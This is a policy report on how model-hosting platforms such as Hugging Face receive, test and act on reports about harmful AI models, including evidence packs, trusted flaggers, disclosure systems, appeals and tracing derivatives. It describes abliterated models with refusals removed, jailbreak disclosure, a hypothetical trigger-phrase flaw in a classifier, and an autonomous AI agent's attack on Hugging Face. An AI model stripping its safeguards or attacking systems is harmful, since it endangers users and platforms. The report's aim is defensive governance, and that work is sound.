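| Complaint | Most useful evidence | What the reporter should leave out |
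|---|---|---|
| Copyright | Prompts, the outputs beside the original work, and proof of ownership | Long extracts, in any public version |
| Personal data | Repeated answers about the person, and where the facts came from | The data itself, in any public version |
| Abuse imagery of adults | The person's statement, plus the title, trigger words and samples on the model's page | New sexual images of the person |
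| Abuse imagery of children | The model's address and description | All images, and any attempt to make them |
| Cyber misuse | Results from isolated test systems, compared with other available models | Working attack code |

The clearest copyright cases involve memorised text. Gorwa and Veale compare it to a compressed file, which the law would presumably treat like the original if everyone knows how to open it. The pack should therefore record how much of the work the reporter had to enter, because the evidence is much stronger if one sentence was enough to produce a page than if the reporter had to supply most of the text. It also helps to run the same test on similar writing that cannot have been in the training data, such as a chapter published after the model was trained, because stock phrases can look like copying. Imitation of an artist's style is harder to assess because courts have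 yet to decide how similar is too similar, so a pack can document the resemblance but not establish whether it is unlawful.

Someone reporting a problem with personal data does not have to prove that the model's answers are true, because European data protection law covers information that relates to an identifiable person even if it is wrong. Repeating a question is still useful, because a consistent answer is more likely to come from the training data than one that changes each time. The person concerned can also provide context that no tester could. For example, if a model combines someone's work biography with posts from an online queer community, only that person may know that they had kept the two separate.

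The UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* provides a partial template for complaints about sexual images of adults. It requires platforms covered by the country's online safety law to let people report intimate images shared without consent. The reporter declares that they are the person shown or acting for them, states that the report is true and made in good faith, identifies the content and gives contact details. This part of the law took effect on 29 June 2026. It relies on the reporter's declaration, which suits a fact that no technical test can establish. But it covers images, not models, so a complaint about a model would also need evidence that the model depicts the person.

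People reporting cyber misuse often have trouble filling in the last field, the rule breached, because a model that is good at finding security flaws does not usually break any rule, and defenders want such models. A reporter should therefore compare the model with its parent and with others that people can already download, to show how much it adds. Anyone who finds a new browser flaw during testing should tell the browser's maker before including details in a report about the model.

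### Trusted flaggers and AI models

A platform has more reason to act quickly on a report if the sender is usually right. Article 22 of the DSA builds on this idea but leaves the decision on each report to the platform. Online platforms must give priority to notices that trusted flaggers submit within their area of expertise and decide on them without undue delay, as Radel-Cormann (2026) explains in *Publication of a study on trusted flaggers and Commission's draft guidelines*.

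A national regulator awards trusted flagger status, which then applies across the EU. According to the European Commission's *Trusted flaggers under the Digital Services Act (DSA)*, applicants must be based in the EU, show expertise in detecting illegal content, work accurately and objectively, and be independent of online platforms. Once they have the status, they must publish annual reports on the notices they send and what the platforms did about them.

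There were more than 70 trusted flaggers in mid-2026, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission seeks contributions on draft guidelines on trusted flaggers under DSA*. The Commission's list includes child protection charities, anti-piracy groups, the Central Bank of Ireland (for scams) and an animal welfare fund. About a third of the organisations work at least partly on intellectual property. As of spring 2026, none appears to have had AI models among its listed areas of expertise.

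Some trusted flaggers could report models within their own fields. HateAid, a German organisation, is a trusted flagger for cyber violence against women, so a model for digitally undressing women seems to fall within its remit. It could judge the model's page as well as anyone. But trusted flagger status does not show that it can test a model, and a platform would have less reason to trust it on a technical question, such as whether a derivative model behaves differently from its parent.

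Nothing in the Commission's summary of the criteria would stop a regulator from appointing a group of AI testers as a trusted flagger. The larger obstacle is that trusted flaggers report illegal content, and many worrying models are legal. A platform would have to make its own arrangements for reports about legal models, which the DSA allows. Hugging Face already has similar arrangements with the security firms that scan its files for malware.

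The independence requirement also fits AI models imperfectly, because it concerns ties to platforms, and a rival of the model's developer may have just as strong an interest in the result. After Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, a testing group that depended on Nvidia would presumably struggle to qualify. A group that depended on another chip maker or model developer might qualify more easily, unless the regulator decided that it was not objective.

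In May 2026 the European Commission published draft guidelines on awarding, suspending and revoking trusted flagger status, along with advice on how platforms should process trusted flaggers' notices (introduced in *Draft Commission guidelines on trusted flaggers*, 2026). It planned to adopt a final version in the second half of the year but does not seem to have done so yet.

### Sending one report to everyone affected

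Software security has an older system for outside reports, called coordinated disclosure. A researcher who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately, gives it time to prepare a fix, and then publishes. In 2025 more than 30 researchers proposed a similar system for AI. Shayne Longpre, the MIT doctoral student who led the work, called the existing situation "a little bit of the Wild West", according to the MIT Media Lab's *Researchers Propose a Better Way to Report Dangerous AI Flaws*.

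Longpre and colleagues proposed a standard flaw report to accompany rules for good-faith testing. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* describes these rules, under which testers should do no harm to users, protect privacy and report responsibly. Testers who follow them would get legal protection. Longpre and colleagues also called for a body to pass each report to every party the flaw affects.

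This last idea addresses how long it takes to report one attack to many organisations. An attack that works on one AI system often works on others, so a responsible researcher may need to warn a dozen organisations. Filling in all their forms could take a day or more, according to *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026). Many people just post the attack on social media instead.

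In July 2026 Zhu and colleagues released FLARE-AI, a free reporting system developed with 49 experts from 32 organisations. They consulted Hugging Face, Anthropic and Google, among others. Everyone must complete six core fields, and further questions appear only when relevant, up to a total of 30. The system then produces a machine-readable file and suggests developers, security bodies and incident databases that should receive it. The short core form suits members of the public, and the optional fields can hold much of the evidence pack described above.

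FLARE-AI was still a demonstration when it launched, and only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports directly. To report to any other organisation, researchers had to download the finished file and send it themselves. In August, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, wrote that researchers still lacked a safe and reliable way to tell AI companies about jailbreaks. Gleave runs FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, so he has an interest in better treatment for researchers but is also well placed to know how companies treat them. Of the three parts of the 2025 proposal, the standard report has therefore made the most progress. The routing system exists only in part, and legal protection seems to be the furthest behind.

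The protection companies could offer is also limited. A developer can promise not to sue testers or close their accounts. This matters a great deal for a closed model, which nobody can test without an account, but less for an open-weight model that a tester has already downloaded. The licence may still restrict what the tester does with that model. No company can promise that the police will not prosecute, or that a person whose data appears in a test will not complain.

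When a report concerns an open-weight model, deployers and hosting platforms should get it as early as the developer does. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it. But the developer of an open-weight model cannot update the copies people already have, or the derivatives they have made. Deployers can add filters to their own products, and hosting platforms can warn users or point them to a safer version. Keeping the report secret while they prepare is still useful, but it won't protect people who never update.

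Sending a report to everyone involved could backfire when the person who adapted the model intended the abuse. Someone who adapted a model in good faith needs to know about its flaws. But the man in the earlier example, who tuned an image generator to make sexual pictures of a woman he knew, would only learn from a report that he should upload his version somewhere else. Reports of deliberate abuse should go to the platform, and if necessary the police, before anyone contacts the uploader.

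### When the test itself is a crime

A tester who checks whether a model can produce child abuse images may commit a crime if the model produces one. In the UK it is illegal to make or possess such images for any reason, including research, so developers and charities have had to rely on indirect and imperfect methods, according to AISI's *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*. The images would be the most convincing evidence in a report, but attaching them would spread them. FLARE-AI asks about this material at the first step and sends the reporter to the appropriate authorities instead of accepting it.

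The UK government's solution is to authorise particular testers. Ministers announced the plan in November 2025, and Lord Hanson, a Home Office minister, put the amendments to the House of Lords that month (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025). According to the UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, the candidates include AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation, which finds abuse images online and works to get them removed.

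Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets a secretary of state create a defence for authorised people who carry out two kinds of test. One is investigating whether someone made or adapted a model to produce illegal material, which would suit a suspicious derivative reported to a platform. The other is checking whether a model could produce such material regardless of its maker's intent, which would suit a general image generator before its release.

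As well as offences involving child abuse images, a defence could cover making fake intimate images of adults and possessing extreme pornography. Ministers could therefore authorise someone to test undressing tools like those in the AI Forensics study. This would protect the tester from prosecution, but using a real woman's photograph without asking her would still be wrong.

None of this means that testing is legal yet. Section 111 came into force on 29 June 2026, two months after the act passed, but it only gives ministers the power to write regulations. They have to make those regulations, with Parliament's approval, and then authorise each tester before anyone can rely on the defence. The version of the act published in late August showed the power in force, and it is unclear whether ministers have used it since. Until they do, a researcher who tests a model directly for this material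 still risks prosecution. (The act's separate offence of making or supplying models built for child abuse images had not come into force by then either.)

The regulations may set conditions, allow ministers to suspend or withdraw an authorisation, and require testers to pay fees to recover the government's costs. AISI is helping to design the safeguards, which are meant to stop images from leaking and protect the wellbeing of the people doing the tests.

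Even when it is running, the scheme will cover only a tiny part of the problem. AISI expects the government to authorise only a small number of organisations, which could test only a small fraction of the models on Hugging Face. They would do the most good by testing popular base models and the few derivatives that platforms find hardest to judge. AISI warns that checks on base models before release cannot fully prevent misuse, especially of open-weight models that people run at home. The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reports that some campaigners also told the government it needed to do more.

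A platform without its own authorisation could not lawfully repeat an authorised tester's test, so it would have to accept or reject the finding largely on trust. That is a good reason to be strict about who gets authorised, and perhaps to have a second authorised tester recheck a sample of the first one's work. The defence applies only to UK offences, so a tester in London working with a platform's staff in New York or Paris would need advice on the law there too.

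Platforms don't need to wait for evidence from outside researchers when a model's page makes its purpose obvious. AISI and the child safety organisation Thorn have published a protocol with measures that platforms can take without testing for illegal images, including monitoring, access controls and a process for responding to misuse.

### Reports that are mistaken, partisan or self-interested

Making it easier to report models will also bring in more bad reports. Platforms fear a flood of unjustified requests, and some critics have called the EU's trusted flaggers an "opinion police", according to heise's *Digital Services Act*. The fear is reasonable because a false report takes very little effort to send and may cause an honest uploader to lose their audience.

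Mistakes are the easiest problem to deal with, at least when the platform can rerun the test. Suppose a platform gets 1,000 reports with evidence packs, of which 800 are wrong. Full reviews at two hours each would take 2,000 hours. Trying ten prompts for each report might take 15 minutes per report, or 250 hours in total, and would expose most of the reports that described the model's behaviour incorrectly. It would not catch reports in which the researcher described the behaviour correctly but misunderstood the rule.

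Political complaints can be accurate about what a model does. Hugging Face removed satirical models that made China's leader, Xi Jinping, appear to sing. The justification was a loosely written licence for the underlying voice software. Nobody needed a technical test to show that the models imitated Xi. Gorwa and Veale found no sign that staff discussed the decision publicly, though staff had done so with GPT-4chan. They warn that vague licences give commercial and political actors a pretext to demand the removal of legitimate models, and they doubt that platforms should enforce such licences on their own initiative.

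Requiring the report to state clearly which rule was breached might have helped in the Xi case, where more evidence about the model would not have. A reporter who has to name a specific rule and explain how the model breaks it will find it harder to present a political objection as a technical one. Platforms could also ask whether they would remove a similar model of a different politician.

A competitor's report may be accurate but selective, which was the concern with Anthropic's study of GLM-5.3. A platform that receives such a report should run the same test on comparable models, ideally including the reporter's own if the platform hosts any. The evidence pack should also have an eighth field, in which reporters disclose who paid for the work and whether they sell a competing product. If there is a conflict of interest, the platform should check the claim more carefully but not reject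 it for that reason.

Requiring reporters to give their names would discourage some malicious complaints. Article 16 of the DSA provides for notices to include the sender's name and email address, except when they concern child sexual abuse offences. It also provides for a statement that the sender believes the notice is accurate and complete. There is a case for giving more protection to people who report models, because a woman reporting a model that her former partner made of her may have good reason to fear that he will find out. The platform can know who she is without telling the uploader.

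When a platform cannot rerun a test, it has to rely more on the reporter's track record. The annual reports of trusted flaggers could help, since they cover the notices sent and how platforms responded. But if a platform often rejects a flagger's notices, either the flagger or the platform may be careless. Someone independent of both would need to recheck a sample of the rejected notices to find out which.

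## Deciding what to do with a reported model, and appeals

After confirming a report, a platform must decide how to respond, and deleting the model is only one option. Hugging Face's content policy lets staff ask the uploader for changes, lower the model's ranking, label it, disable access to it, or suspend or close the account. The wording appears in ConductAtlas' *Account Suspension and Termination Authority*, part of an archive of companies' terms. The table lists the responses from mildest to most severe.

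| Response | What it prevents | What it cannot do about copies already downloaded |
|---|---|---|
| Warning label | Opening the page by accident | A re-uploaded copy may leave the label off |
| Lower visibility | Finding the model by chance in search results or trending lists | People who have the file can still pass it on |
| Gating | Casual and anonymous downloads | The file works for anyone the first downloader gives it to |
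| Switching off in-browser use and deployment | Use by people who lack the skill or hardware to run the model | Copies still run at home or on another company's servers |
| Removal | New downloads from that page | Existing copies keep working, and their owners can upload them again |
| Account ban | More uploads from the same account | The user keeps the files and can open a new account |

A label does little to stop someone who wants the model. According to Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3*, the platform's "Not For All Audiences" tag produces a pop-up that visitors can dismiss with one click.

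Gating can be much stricter, depending on who checks the users. When Meta released its Llama 2 models, Hugging Face gave access only to people whose email addresses were on a list from Meta. But uploaders normally manage access themselves, and as of 2023 the platform did not verify the contact details that users gave. Gorwa and Veale suggest that such gating could amount to "friction theatre". Small developers rarely have the resources to check applicants, and someone who built a model for abuse doesn't want to check them.

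Removal may be more effective than it looks from the table, because many users never re-upload a deleted model. Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people after changing its rules in May 2025, according to 404 Media. Users re-uploaded about 5,000 to Hugging Face, roughly a tenth of that number, although others may have gone elsewhere.

The platform also has to decide whether to leave the model up during the review. Suppose people download a reported model 200 times a day and the review takes five days. Leaving the model up allows another 1,000 copies that nobody can recall, while blocking downloads delays an honest uploader by five days. That favours a temporary block when the possible harm is severe. But a competitor could then delay a launch just by sending a report, so the platform should first run a quick check, such as the ten-prompt test described above.

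### Four decisions, and who supplied the analysis

Outsiders supplied most of the analysis of GPT-4chan, the chatbot trained on forum posts, and Hugging Face's staff decided what to do with it. One graduate student tried the browser demo four times, using harmless tweets as prompts. One reply was a racial slur, and another turned a sentence about climate change into a conspiracy theory about Jews. Kilcher, the model's creator, had said openly what it was trained on, so there was little doubt about what it could do, even though four attempts would be weak evidence for most claims.

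People disagreed about whether to host the model. One user objected that "a model is a tool". Kilcher could defend his project in the same public discussion, where several executives explained their thinking. When staff blocked the files, they left the page up, so people could still read the arguments.

Hugging Face was much less open about the singing models of Xi Jinping. It published one takedown request, from August 2023, with parts blacked out. It published no request for another model, whose name referred to Winnie the Pooh, a nickname Xi's critics use for him. It is therefore unclear whether the complaints came from the makers of the voice software, a government or someone else. The discussion pages disappeared along with the models.

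A co-founder of Hugging Face removed one of the AI models that sang in Xi Jinping's voice, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping*. The co-founder's reasons were that the licence of the underlying voice software prohibited political uses and that Hugging Face's own terms prohibited impersonation without consent. But 404 Media found that the site still hosted essentially similar models of the voice of Joe Biden, then the US president. Both reasons seem to apply to those models too.

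China had recently blocked Hugging Face, so the difference raised suspicion that the company wanted to please the Chinese government. It doesn't prove that motive, since nobody may have complained about the Biden models, but Hugging Face published too little to rule it out. In 2021, GitHub received a similar request, based on Chinese law, about Xi voice tools and apparently refused to remove them worldwide.

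GitHub's disputes show two ways of getting outside analysis. In the *youtube-dl* case, it took legal advice and reversed its decision. A 2021 dispute concerned dual-use code, which serves both attackers and defenders. GitHub had removed a researcher's demonstration of how to attack Microsoft Exchange, a widely used email server, through a set of flaws called ProxyLogon. Hacking groups were already exploiting the flaws, but researchers routinely publish such code once a fix is available so that others can test their defences.

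GitHub then proposed a rule against exploits that support "ongoing and active attacks" and asked for comments. Most of those who replied disliked it, according to SecurityWeek, and one complained that GitHub was appointing itself the police. GitHub kept the power to decide, but its users' expertise led it to narrow the rule. GitHub's *Active Malware or Exploits* permits dual-use code and allows restrictions only in rare cases of very widespread abuse, when attackers use GitHub itself to deliver the code. Even then, GitHub's usual response is to require a login.

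The fourth decision is the hardest to explain. In early October 2026, Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3 with "abliterated for offensive cyber" in its name. "Abliterated" means someone has removed the part of the model that makes it refuse requests. Stokel-Walker found that the same uploader still had another abliterated GLM-5.3 on the site, behind a page of conditions that users must accept. A different uploader's version, "built for offensive cybersecurity" according to its description, was also still there.

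Hugging Face's policy prohibits models designed to gain unauthorised access to computers. That could explain why it removed a model that advertised attacks and kept one that was merely "abliterated", but not why it also kept the version built for offensive cybersecurity. Staff may have acted on a report about one model and never looked at the others. The company didn't answer Stokel-Walker's questions, so it is unclear who analysed the removed model, or whether anyone ran it.

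In the three decisions about AI models, staff mostly had to interpret a rule and apply it to similar models. None of the decisions seems to have depended on a difficult technical test, so better testers would not have helped much. GitHub's *Synthetic Media and AI Tools* partly solves the problem for abusive sexual imagery and extremist propaganda by listing what staff may consider when they judge a project's purpose, including how its makers configure and market it, which sites they link to and what support they give users. A similar list for hacking models would let uploaders predict which ones a platform will remove.

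A clear rule still needs enforcement. In 2019, GitHub removed copies of DeepNude, a program for undressing women in photographs, after users flagged them, but Gorwa and Veale found several copycat versions on the site in autumn 2023.

### Why licences make the platform a judge

The outcome of the Xi case depended on a licence that few people would have thought of as a content rule. As of August 2023, Hugging Face's policy restricted any content that violated an "applicable License", and the platform had no fixed list of licences it would enforce. Uploaders could choose an existing licence or write their own.

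In an ordinary copyright dispute, the main question is whether the uploader had permission to share the file. Many AI licences also control what people do with a model afterwards. The OpenRAIL licences, which Hugging Face has promoted, forbid uses such as predicting criminality or making undeclared realistic depictions of people. Their share of the platform's model repositories rose from 0.5% in September 2022 to almost 10% four months later. Staff enforcing such a licence have to decide what counts as "realistic", and often have to work out what users are doing on computers the platform cannot see.

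Other licences would involve the platform in stranger disputes. The licence for Falcon 180B, a language model from Abu Dhabi, forbids harming "living beings in any way". Meta's Llama 2 licence ends if a user brings certain copyright claims against Meta. The licence for Baichuan 2, a Chinese model, is published only in Chinese and requires users to obey Chinese law. If an American platform enforced that requirement, it could remove satire for a reason that GitHub apparently rejected in 2021.

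The problem gets worse when an adapter combines several components. Suppose a satirist builds a video tool from an image generator with an OpenRAIL licence and the singing software from the Xi case. She labels every video as fake, which satisfies the first licence, but she mocks politicians, which breaches the second. The platform would be enforcing a ban on politics that it did not write, and the software's developers may not know the tool exists.

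Gorwa and Veale point out that a woman depicted in a sexual image could use OpenRAIL's vague wording to argue for removal of the model that made it. A platform's own rule against sexual images without consent protects her more directly and applies whichever licence the uploader picked. It also doesn't give companies and governments the pretext that vague wording does.

Gorwa and Veale also note that a licence does not control the upload of the base model. The makers of *deepfakes_faceswap*, for example, were not obliged to enforce their notice against abusive uses. A sensible policy would be for platforms to act on a use restriction only when the licence's owner complains and the breach is clear from the model's page, and to rely on their own rules for everything else.

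### Reasons, counter-notices and appeals

An uploader cannot correct a mistake without knowing what the platform thinks is wrong. In *Illegal or restricted content*, a Hugging Face staff member using the name no-mad told the owner of a Space that a private report had led staff to find prohibited material in its gallery. The owner could still edit the Space, and would get it back after removing the material or adding safeguards. The message was polite and practical, but it didn't identify the pictures or the rule they broke.

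Complaints are often public. According to Hugging Face's *Moderation*, someone who uses the "Report" button on a repository chooses between an ethical issue, a legal issue, a fault or "other", and the site then opens a public discussion. This lets the uploader reply and other users add evidence, which is useful in a case like GPT-4chan, but a public discussion is a bad way to report a sexual model of oneself. A private route evidently exists, given the message about the Space, and the platform should offer it first for such complaints.

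Uploaders accused of copyright infringement can send a counter-notice, a formal statement disputing the claim. If it meets the legal requirements, Hugging Face passes it to the complainant, who has 14 US business days to take legal action, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*. If the complainant doesn't, the platform would normally restore the material.

A counter-notice puts pressure on the person complaining to justify the claim, but the uploader has to give up anonymity and may be sued as a result. GitHub's defence fund was meant to make that less frightening. Between June 2021 and September 2023, GitHub offered to connect developers with legal help in more than 40 cases involving alleged circumvention of copy protection, though it is unclear how many accepted. Counter-notices also work badly when the platform has acted on its own initiative, because no outside claimant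 has to sue or drop the claim.

For other decisions, Hugging Face directs complaints to its legal team. EU users who are still unhappy can go to a certified dispute settlement body under the Digital Services Act. Hugging Face commits to taking part in good faith "with the aim of reaching a resolution", according to ConductAtlas' *EU Digital Services Act Dispute Resolution Right*. This is a weaker commitment than agreeing to follow the body's decision.

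The outside body would also need to understand the evidence. It could judge whether a singing model of Xi is satire, but someone would have to run both models to settle whether a derivative writes more scam messages than its parent. The platform should therefore keep the evidence pack, its own test results and a copy of the exact files, because the success of an appeal might otherwise depend on a model that no longer exists.

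People also need a way to appeal when the platform rejects their reports. If only uploaders can appeal, staff will hear about the harmless models they removed but very little about the harmful ones they kept.

Published statistics can reveal mistakes that individual appeals miss, but the usual figures are easy to misread. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 models, 50 uploaders appeal and 20 win. The platform could report that appeals overturned 2% of its removals, while a critic could report that 40% of appeals succeeded. Neither figure is the error rate, since most uploaders never appealed. If an outsider rechecked a random 100 of the 1,000 removals and found ten mistakes, the best estimate would be about 100 wrongful removals, five times as many as the appeals found. The outsider could estimate how many harmful models stayed up by rechecking a random sample of rejected reports.

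Hugging Face had published ten takedown requests from governments and industry by November 2023. GitHub publishes the full text of such requests, which lets outsiders examine the reasoning as well as count the cases. But published requests don't cover anything a platform removes without a request, as happened with the Winnie the Pooh model. A record of every removal, listing the rule applied and the kind of evidence used but withholding names and dangerous prompts, would be more informative.

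### Whether to host models with their safeguards removed

Safeguards can hinder people defending computers. In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent attacked Hugging Face's systems with tens of thousands of automated actions. *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (Forlini, 2026) reports that American models' guardrails interfered with the company's response, so it used a Chinese open-weight model instead. This is good evidence that defenders need models that will discuss attacks, but it is a stronger argument for open-weight models in general than for hosting altered copies of them.

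Security researchers have a more specific reason to want altered models. Testing a company's defences may require reproducing what an attacker's AI would do, and a model that refuses halfway through is not much use for that. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* reports that some security firms find these models valuable for advanced testing, while others prefer to fine-tune existing models themselves.

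The main argument against hosting them is about scale. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but offering the modified models to everyone is a different matter. He called such a collection "a natural magnet for the bad guys". Even Andrew Arditi, who helped discover how a small part of a model's internals controls its refusals, said he felt "a bit torn".

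Anthropic spent a few thousand dollars of computing time on weakening GLM-5.3's refusals, which a large security firm or an organised criminal group could easily afford. The altered copies on Hugging Face therefore make the most difference to people with less money or skill, including students and independent researchers as well as would-be attackers. Nobody seems to have good figures on how many downloads come from each group, so both sides of the debate are partly guessing.

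The hardware needed to run the largest models is another barrier, but a service that rents out an altered model removes it. Abliteration.ai does this with GLM-5.3, through a web browser or a direct connection to the customer's software. Such a service could do more harm than a file that few people can run. But it can also monitor how customers use the model and cut them off, which a hosting platform can't do once it has handed over a file. As of September 2026, Abliteration.ai had not introduced robust identity checks, so it was not yet making full use of that ability.

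On balance, gating access to the most capable altered models seems better than either banning them completely or leaving them open to everyone. A ban would harm small research teams more than organised criminals, while open access gives the models to people who could not have made them. The platform or an independent body that checks identities would have to run the gate, because the uploader of a model marketed for attacks is a poor judge of who should have it. The same checks make little sense for the thousands of small models that add almost nothing to an attacker's abilities.

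### Whether a platform owned by Nvidia could be impartial

Once Nvidia owns Hugging Face, it could benefit if the platform treated Nvidia's models leniently and rivals' models strictly. Its chip business also gives it an incentive to leave popular models up, whoever made them, because more use of open models probably means more demand for chips.

GitHub faced a similar suspicion over the ProxyLogon code, because Microsoft owned both GitHub and the product under attack. TechRadar's *GitHub reveals cunning plan to identify malware and exploits hosted on platform* reports that many people alleged GitHub had acted at Microsoft's request. GitHub replied that its policies already prohibited code for flaws that hackers were exploiting at the time. There is no public proof that Microsoft intervened, but GitHub could not easily show that Microsoft hadn't. GitHub then narrowed the policy after consulting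 users and added a right of appeal, as its *Updates to our policies regarding exploits, malware, and vulnerability research* (2021) explains.

A wealthy owner can also make a platform more willing to resist takedown demands. Microsoft owned GitHub during the *youtube-dl* dispute, and a smaller company might have given in to the record industry. Hugging Face was inconsistent even when it was independent. It removed the Xi models long before the Nvidia deal and the GLM-5.3 derivative before the deal had closed.

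Statistics may not be enough to detect favouritism. Nvidia's models make up only about 0.02% of the platform's catalogue. If people reported all models equally often, about two in 10,000 reports would be about Nvidia's. Its models are probably more popular than average and would attract more reports, but perhaps still too few for a meaningful comparison.

Reviewing individual cases would work better. When a report concerns a model from Nvidia or one of its direct competitors, an outside evaluator that Nvidia did not choose could examine the evidence and recommend a response. Hugging Face would still decide, but would publish the recommendation and explain any departure from it. Outside review would be expensive for every report, but manageable for the few in which the owner has an obvious stake.

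## Sharing test results and tracing copies of a model

A test result describes one model file, but people may be using hundreds of copies and derivatives under other names. Before anyone can warn those users, someone has to work out which other models the finding applies to and who runs them.

### Recognising a copy or a derivative

A cryptographic hash is a short code that software calculates from the contents of a file. Identical files have the same hash whatever their names, and two different files will practically never share one. A platform can therefore compare the hash of each upload with those of known harmful models, without running the uploaded model. But the hash changes completely if someone alters a single parameter, converts the file to another format or edits a note stored inside it. Hashing only the parameters prevents edited notes from changing the hash, but fine-tuning or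 compression still produces a new one.

A digital signature shows who published a file. The developer signs the file's hash with a secret key, and anyone can use the matching public key to confirm that the developer signed that exact file. This helps a deployer who finds GLM-5.3 on an unfamiliar account and wants to know whether it is Z.ai's original file. A signature doesn't show that the model is safe, since malicious uploaders can sign files too. The developer's signature also stops matching if the file changes at all. Someone who modifies the model can sign the new version along with the hash of the model they started from. That signature proves who made the claim about the model's origin, but the claim may still be false.

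Declared lineage can be used to trace the changed models that hashes and signatures miss, as long as the uploader is honest about the parent. But the lineage tag normally names the parent without its exact version, so if the developer later fixes a flaw, the tag doesn't show whether a derivative came from the faulty version or the corrected one.

Comparing two models' parameters can help show whether one was derived from the other, without relying on the uploader's honesty. Fine-tuning usually changes each parameter only slightly, so a derivative's parameters stay close to its parent's. One common measure, cosine similarity, is 1 when two sets of numbers are in the same proportions and about 0 when they are unrelated. If fine-tuning makes random changes whose overall size is 5% of the original parameters, the score is still about 0.999. Two models that different teams trained from scratch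 would usually score close to 0.

This method has gaps too. Many people who adapt a model publish only a LoRA, a small file of changes to the base model, which has none of the original parameters to compare. Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can reorder its internal units, which makes a simple comparison fail without changing the model's answers. A model trained on another model's answers may pick up its faults even though their parameters are not similar. Comparing every pair of models is also impractical, because 3 million models make about 4.5 trillion pairs. A platform would have to compare each upload with a few hundred popular base models instead, and would miss derivatives of obscure ones.

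### The models that moved from Civitai to Hugging Face

Hashes are most useful when people copy a model without changing it, as they seem to have done after Civitai announced its ban on models of real people in May 2025. In July, 404 Media reported that users had organised on the chat service Discord to save these models and upload them to Hugging Face. Some shared a program that moved the models in batches.

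The uploaders gave the copies names such as "LORA" or "Test model", so searching Hugging Face for a celebrity's name would not find them. A separate website indexed the copies. Visitors could enter a model's old name, old Civitai link or hash, and get sample pictures and links to the copies.

The reporter found the copies by entering the deleted models' names, links and hashes into the same index. Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic, researchers at the University of Zurich, had compiled these in a spreadsheet. The people evading the ban therefore had a working system for tracing models across platforms, which the platforms themselves apparently lacked.

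Civitai identifies every model it hosts by its hash, so with almost no effort it could have given Hugging Face the hashes of the deleted models to check new uploads against. The uploaders would probably have responded by using a program to change one number in each file, which changes the hash. Hugging Face would then have had to compare the parameters of the uploaded LoRAs with those of the deleted ones, which is slower but harder to evade.

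With the list, moderators would have known whom each model depicted, which the new names concealed. They could then have applied their own rule on sexual content made without consent. A match would not have settled what to do with a model, however, because Hugging Face's content policy did not explicitly forbid models of real people, and two of the copies depicted Vladimir Putin, whom someone might well want to mock.

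Removing files one at a time also leaves their uploaders free to post again. *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official*, Transformer's follow-up to its earlier investigation, reported that most of the users Transformer had identified still seemed to have accounts, although some or all of their content was gone.

### How flaws spread, and how often lineage is missing

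Nguyen and colleagues traced 419 derivatives to only 136 of the 16,977 models flagged as security risks. Four of these parent models accounted for nearly half of the derivatives, including 100 from the object-detection model YOLO11. A platform could therefore reach many of the known derivatives by starting with a few popular parents.

Scanners had also flagged 43 of the 419 derivatives. More may have inherited a flaw, because nobody has scanned them all. The sentiment classifier *distilbert-student*, whose file can run hidden code when someone loads it, has 24 derivatives with almost 12,000 downloads in total. Only four of the 24 had moved to the safer Safetensors format, and most had no scan result.

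Flagged models also turn up in products that have no lineage tag. Nguyen and colleagues found them in 1,239 Spaces, and found 185 software packages from projects that refer to them. Most of the packages were container images, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run. Someone who installs one of these packages won't see a warning on the original model's page.

Neither of the two large studies from late 2026 measures how often uploaders leave out a model's parent. Nguyen and colleagues found that 22% of the flagged models declared a parent, but the other 78% include models that never had one, and flagged models may not be typical of the whole platform. A platform could estimate the rate by taking a random sample of models with no declared parent and comparing their parameters with those of popular base models.

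The supply-chain map by Cen and colleagues could help a developer find companies that use its model through someone else, though it can't identify derivatives. One entry records that ByteDance uses OpenAI's models through a Microsoft licence, so a warning from OpenAI might have to go through Microsoft. The data seem fairly reliable. The researchers checked 50 relationships chosen at random and fully confirmed 45, and for four of the others they could no longer check the source. But the map leaves out private deals, which many of the customers who need a warning may have signed.

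Developers of ordinary software can get automatic alerts when a project uses a package with a known flaw, and can record the hash of each package so that nobody can swap it unnoticed. Nguyen and colleagues found no mature equivalent for models. Hugging Face recommends that developers specify the exact version of a model, but doesn't require it. Specifying the version protects a product against later tampering, but also prevents it from receiving a fix, so its developers have a greater need for alerts about flaws.

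### Following one flaw through a model's derivatives

Suppose a researcher finds a second flaw in *distilbert-student*. The model rates a customer review as positive whenever it contains a certain meaningless phrase, however angry the rest is. Because the flaw is in the parameters, changing the file format would not remove it. This flaw is invented, but the numbers of derivatives and Spaces are real. The warnings could go out as follows.

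| Day | Who hears about it | What they test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The initial developer | The exact version in the report, then older versions to find when the flaw began |
| 0 | The hosting platform | The 24 declared derivatives, and any others that it finds by comparing parameters |
| 3 | Adapters whose models are affected | Their own derivative, on the kind of text it was made for |
| 3 | Owners of the 82 Spaces that use the model, and other deployers the platform can identify | The whole product, since another component may remove the phrase first |
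| 14 | The same adapters and deployers, once there is a corrected model | The flaw again, and then ordinary accuracy |
| 30 | The public | Any private copy or derivative |

The platform needs the first three days to work out whom to warn. Deployers should not have to wait for the adapters, since a deployer can block the phrase in an afternoon while an adapter may need weeks to retrain the model. The public notice comes last because dishonest sellers can also learn from it how to fake a good review. It is still needed to reach companies that run the model privately, since the platform can't identify them.

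To benefit from the developer's correction, anyone who fine-tuned the original model has to repeat the fine-tuning on the corrected model and rerun the usual tests. Someone who published a LoRA may have less to do, since the LoRA might work unchanged with the corrected base model, but they would still need to test the combination.

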